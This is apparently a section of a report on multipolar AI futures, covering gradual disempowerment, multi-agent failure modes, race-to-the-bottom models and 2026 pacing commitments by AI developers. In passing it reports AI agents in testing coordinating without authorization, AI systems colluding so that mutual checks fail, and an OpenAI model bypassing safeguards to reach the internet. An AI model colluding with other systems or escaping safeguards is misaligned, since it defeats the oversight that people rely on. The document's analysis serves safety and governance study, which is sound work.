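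But competition only forces companies to produce efficiently, not to spend their profits in any particular way. A fully automated company that faithfully served its shareholders could join the same web and spend its profits on things they wanted. Critch's ending therefore needs a further assumption, perhaps that the companies' AI has goals nobody intended, as in his story, or that serving people costs so much that the companies that do it fall behind.

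The cost of sharing profits with people might not matter much for a long time. Suppose two automated companies start at the same size and can grow by 30% a year if they reinvest all their profits. One pays out a tenth of its profits to people and grows by 27% a year. After 30 years it is about half as large as its rival, but more than a thousand times its original size. Governments would have decades to tax or regulate both companies. The danger is greater if nobody can tell which companies still serve people.

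### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments may not be a reliable safeguard, because AI would weaken people's influence over them too. Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the institutions need people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to paying for labour. Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

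States funded by oil revenue need their citizens less and often respond to them less. Taxes on AI profits could put every government in that position. Paying people an income to make up for falling wages would leave them dependent on a state that no longer needed them. Culture could also come to depend less on people. In the past, an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them, but AI systems could keep spreading one without human followers.

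People could grow richer while losing their say over the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs, for example because AI-run companies outbid them for land and energy.

This account assumes the least about what form AI takes. It applies whether AI consists of general models or narrow services, and even if every system follows its instructions. It requires only that machines do almost everything people do, better and more cheaply, which has not happened as of 2026.

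*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. This is a strong assumption, because people who lose their income also stop buying things, and they can strike or vote for politicians who promise to intervene. They have the most leverage early on, while companies and governments still need them. The argument for gradual disempowerment is therefore strongest if the danger stays hidden during that period, and a few years of rising wages could help hide it.

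### Are several powers safer than one?

Several powers can check one another, so a mistake by one of them need not be final. If a single dominant power had an AI with bad goals, there might be nobody left to correct it. Suppose each power has a 10% chance of ending up with an AI that turns against people. The benefit of having several powers then depends on whether the others could contain such an AI.

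| Situation | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| One dominant power | 10% |
| Five independent powers, and disaster requires at least three to go wrong | 0.9% |
| Five independent powers, and any one could cause disaster | 41% |
| Five powers whose AI systems all share the same flaw | 10% |

A world with five powerful AI systems is much safer than a world with one if most of them can contain the rest, but much more dangerous if any one of them could cause a catastrophe alone, for example by releasing an engineered virus.

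AI agents could well share flaws, because many of them run on a few similar models. Suppose three AI reviewers each miss 10% of the errors in a plan. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of the errors will get past all three. But if half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, about 5% will get past them, fifty times as many. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, warns that such a failure can look like genuine agreement, because every agent confidently reaches the same wrong conclusion.

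Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe three ways in which groups of AI agents can fail:

- In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but fail to work together, perhaps because they choose incompatible strategies.
- In conflict, agents have different goals and fail to cooperate.
- In collusion, agents cooperate when people want them to compete.

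Owners can still come into conflict even if each AI is loyal to its owner. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 units to each, and each would lose 10 units by fighting, whether it won or not. If each state's AI estimates a 70% chance of winning, each state expects to gain 60 from fighting. No division of 100 units can give both states 60, so they may fight. If both thought their chances were even, each would expect only 40 from fighting, and an equal split would be better for both.

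More capable AI might reduce such misjudgements, and two AI systems might be able to inspect each other's code to confirm that a promise was sincere. But states would still have reasons to hide or exaggerate their strength. Hammond and colleagues also warn that AI could make it easier to commit to threats, including mistaken ones that nobody could withdraw. Competition may also push developers to cut safety work.

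Collusion would undermine the argument for mutual checks most directly, because the systems meant to watch one another would be working together. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Emilio Calvano and others in which simple pricing programs learned to keep prices high without communicating. In July 2026, AI agents being tested coordinated with one another without authorization.

Drexler thought people could easily disrupt collusion among AI systems by giving them different knowledge and roles, rewarding some for finding faults in others' proposals, and stopping them from remembering past dealings. These precautions are sensible, but they conflict with how companies want to use agents. Copies of one model that share messages and memory are cheaper to manage and better at long projects, but they also have more opportunities to collude.

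In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider the further risk that a group of agents could become generally intelligent before any single agent does. For instance, an agent writing a financial report could assign a second agent to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse them. The group would have an ability that none of its members had. Better software for assigning tasks could suddenly make such a group much more capable, and tests of individual models would not reveal the change.

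It now seems less likely than it did in December 2025 that general AI will first appear in a group of agents rather than a single model. Tomašev and colleagues noted then that most models had time horizons below three hours, and the best single models have improved greatly since. But testing groups is still a problem, because even very capable agents can do things together that none of them could do alone.

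The proposed safeguards include rules for markets in which agents trade, safety standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole network, and regulation. Agents would operate in an enclosed market, with people checking payments, code and messages before these affect the outside world. However, *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes agents joining the existing human economy as the default. An enclosed market would be safer but slower, so companies would probably accept one only if their competitors had to do the same.

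### Would a multipolar world last?

Bostrom thought that a world with several powers might still become a singleton, through conquest or agreement. One power could gain a decisive lead in a later technological transition. Organisations might also grow much larger than they can today. Human companies become harder to manage as they grow, partly because employees have their own interests. An organisation made up of copies of an AI that shared one goal would have less of this problem. Tomašev and colleagues add that one coordinating agent could deal with every other agent without layers of managers.

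Powers that wanted to avoid war might instead create a common body, perhaps itself an AI, to enforce a treaty. If that body were strong enough, it would be a singleton, meaning a single decision-making agency, even if every country kept its own government.

Little formal work addresses whether several AI powers could coexist for long. Models of AI races mostly describe the period before anyone wins, and Davidson's work on one country outgrowing the others concerns economic size more than war or treaties. The growth equation for automated AI research gives a limited answer for two isolated powers with the same number of chips. Suppose the leader's software is 25% better than its rival's, so the leader has 56% of their combined software quality, and the quality of its software next doubles in six months.

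| λ − β | Leader's share at the start | Leader's share after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56% | 80% |
| 0 | 56% | 56% |
| −0.5 | 56% | 52% |

In this model, a small lead grows if λ exceeds β, the same condition that allows an intelligence explosion. If ideas get harder to find too quickly for an explosion, the rival catches up. But real powers can copy one another and deter attacks with nuclear weapons, so one power might not come to dominate even if software leads strongly tended to grow.

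A lasting balance between powers might also leave people with no influence over them. This could happen in a production web or after gradual disempowerment, with many automated companies and states competing indefinitely and none of them dominating.

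## Can competing developers and states slow down together?

Rival developers may keep racing even if they would all prefer to go slower, because anyone who slows down alone risks losing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) developed a simple mathematical model of this problem in *Racing to the precipice*, and later work still builds on it.

### A race in which safety costs speed

In the model, each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c − s* builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

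A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all choose the same *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when

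*s = µ ÷ (e × n)*

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, full enmity and a µ of 1.5, both choose a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25%. Both would do better at complete safety, since each would still win half the time and nobody would risk a disaster. But if one team chose complete safety, the other could gain by cutting corners.

The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for a µ of 1.5:

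| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk. Adding teams usually raises it, but can lower it when capability matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. For example, when µ, the importance of capability relative to corner-cutting, is 6 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2% to 0.5%, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team rarely beats four others.

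Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When each of two hostile teams knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of *c*/2. The strongest possible team still chooses 0.75, but every weaker team chooses less to make up for its weakness. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the danger grows as the gap between the top two narrows, because the leader chooses less safety. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a hostile rival chooses a safety level of 0.3, since the rival could then overtake it only by accepting certain disaster.

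### Models that change the result

The model assumes that safety always slows a team down by the same amount. If each unit of safety reduced speed by only three-quarters of a unit, the two hostile teams that know nothing would both choose complete safety. If safety made a team faster, no team would have a reason to cut it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes something like this as a "race to the top". He says recruits choose Anthropic for its responsible practices, and rivals become more interested in those practices when they hear that recruits value them. This could work for precautions that recruits and customers notice and value, but it does less to offset what a developer loses by delaying a model.

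More information can also reduce the danger. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that learn about each other's capabilities. They compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but discovering that they are close encourages them to take more risks. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly affects the chance of winning.

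Studies differ on how a country or company behaves when it is behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. They also responded to their opponent's last move. *The IAEA Solution* suggests a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards for leading are high, this is true only for some sizes of gap between the two.

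In September 2026, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* examined whether two profit-seeking companies could slow down without government involvement. In its model, each company can change its speed at any time, while safety research gradually raises the level of capability that is safe. In one equilibrium, both companies always race. In the other, the follower races, while the leader goes a chosen distance beyond the safe level and then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate risk, both equilibria are stable, so the result depends on what each company expects the other to do. The racing equilibrium remains even when safety research is nearly as fast as AI development.

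According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh's work on this two-firm problem finds that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. This seems to be the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and can't respond to each other. Companies that slow down over months need to know whether a rival is still holding back, ideally without learning how close the rival is to overtaking them.

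States might accept a halt out of self-interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives a racing country a safety level of 0.85 and values coming second safely at 1 − *W*, where *W* is the loss from not winning. If 0.85 is the chance of avoiding disaster, even certain victory in a race is worth only 0.85, so a country that would lose less than 15% by coming second should prefer a moratorium. Uncertainty also makes a moratorium more attractive to the laggard, by giving it a better chance of winning without racing. Under a joint moratorium, a leader that is one unit ahead wins 88% of the time if uncertainty is low (σ = 0.5), but 62% if it is high (σ = 2).

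### What developers and governments did in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow automated AI development. The statement did not ask for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. A Google employee also signed, who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the statement and Meta declined to comment, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026).

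Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Current models are worth studying, and he thought an extra year or two for that work could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

- Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
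- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported it. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month, after one of its models bypassed safeguards and reached the internet.

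On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (The Hitavada, 2026) lists commitments to internal risk reviews, outside auditors and independent review by company boards. None of these commitments addresses how fast the companies develop their systems.

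The United States and China have also mostly discussed accidents rather than the pace of AI development. In September, senior officials discussed a system for notifying each other of serious AI incidents. The system was still not operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The two governments planned to use that month's Asia-Pacific summit to work on these notifications and on sharing methods for testing advanced AI. These measures could prevent a misunderstanding from becoming a crisis, but they would not require either country to slow down.

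Anthropic and OpenAI both made announcements on 30 November. Anthropic delayed the main training run for its next model from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its security and alignment work was not ready. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues and that the company is moving more than 100 additional staff to safety and related work. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that makes every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

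OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before passing each successive threshold. The paper suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. OpenAI published its own figures as a first step. Perplexity is objective and easy to calculate, but it could miss abilities that a model gains in later training, such as hacking.

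### Which steps can outsiders check?

The companies' delays did not depend on what rivals did, but they are the hardest steps to verify. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. The blog's author still believes the delay is real because Anthropic mentioned it in its October stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. In June he had criticised an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same, which he thought the company would never have to keep.

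| Step | Depends on rivals? | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | No | Mainly the company's own account |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | No | The company's own account, including its stock-market filing |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | No | Little, unless evaluators inside the company monitor it |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | No | Whatever the evaluators can publish |
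| White House accord | Six companies signed together | Audits, but the accord is voluntary |
| Legal wait of 60–90 days | Yes, it would bind all frontier developers | Whatever access the law gives inspectors |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Yes | Perplexity, if all companies measure it the same way |
| US–China incident warnings | Yes | Incidents that the other side chooses to report |

Embedded evaluators are the most promising of these because they could check a company's conduct without giving its secrets to competitors. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. METR's work at Anthropic showed that outsiders can get deep access, but the company can keep much of what they find from the public. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments consider requiring standard reports on automated research, because existing rules either don't properly cover the use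 of AI inside companies or don't specify what to measure.

Checking a foreign government is much harder. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy, and that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. Secrecy also makes it harder to deter rivals by threatening sabotage.

### Would a slowdown hand the lead to someone else?

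*Some Simple Economics of AGI* presents the objection as a prisoner's dilemma. It defines each country's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone becomes less secure. That conclusion follows from the formula, but the formula leaves out the risk of a disaster that would hit both countries. If that risk is large enough, racing can make a country less safe even when it wins.

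ChinaTalk also doubts that China would simply take over the lead, because Chinese developers rely heavily on American progress. If US companies held back each new model for six more months, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from it. Delaying releases would not slow research inside the US companies, but limiting their computing power would, and such limits might reduce the US lead less than people expect. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a developer that gave up half of its computing power would fall only about three months behind where it would otherwise have been. A long halt would reduce the lead far more, because China could keep advancing on its own, though more slowly.

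The objection is stronger for other American companies. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. The median model to top Epoch AI's index has stayed there for about seven weeks, so Anthropic could easily lose first place during a six-week delay. This is a good reason for a rule that binds everyone. One critic of Amodei's proposal replies that such rules would let established companies shut out competitors and would put too much trust in the regulator.

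Others think the voluntary steps are far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a case in which AI needs six more generations to reach a dangerous level. A 14-day wait for each generation would add at most 12 weeks in total. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which is close to the extra time Amodei wanted. The actual delay could be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait.

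A fixed wait also has more effect as development speeds up. If a generation takes three months, a 14-day wait makes it about 15% longer and a 90-day wait doubles it. If AI shortened the generation to one month, a 90-day wait would make it four times as long. The wait would set a minimum generation time, whereas a runaway feedback loop needs that time to keep shrinking. This would work only if every leading developer obeyed and inspectors could tell safety research from research that makes models more capable.

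### What a slowdown does to forecasts

Most published dates for advanced AI assume that nobody deliberately slows down, so they are not predictions of what will happen under a slowdown. Some state this assumption openly, like the AI Futures Project's November forecast. Others make it implicitly by extending recent trends, like Chan and colleagues' mid-2028 date for automating months-long research projects.

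An overall forecast also depends on how likely a slowdown is and how much it would delay AI progress. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 if development continues freely, and a 20% chance if governments enforce a strict slowdown. If she thinks the two futures are equally likely, her overall probability is 40%.

The steps taken by early December justify only a small correction. A six-week delay at one company moves its own dates by at most six weeks, and may not move the date for the industry, which depends on whichever developer gets there first.
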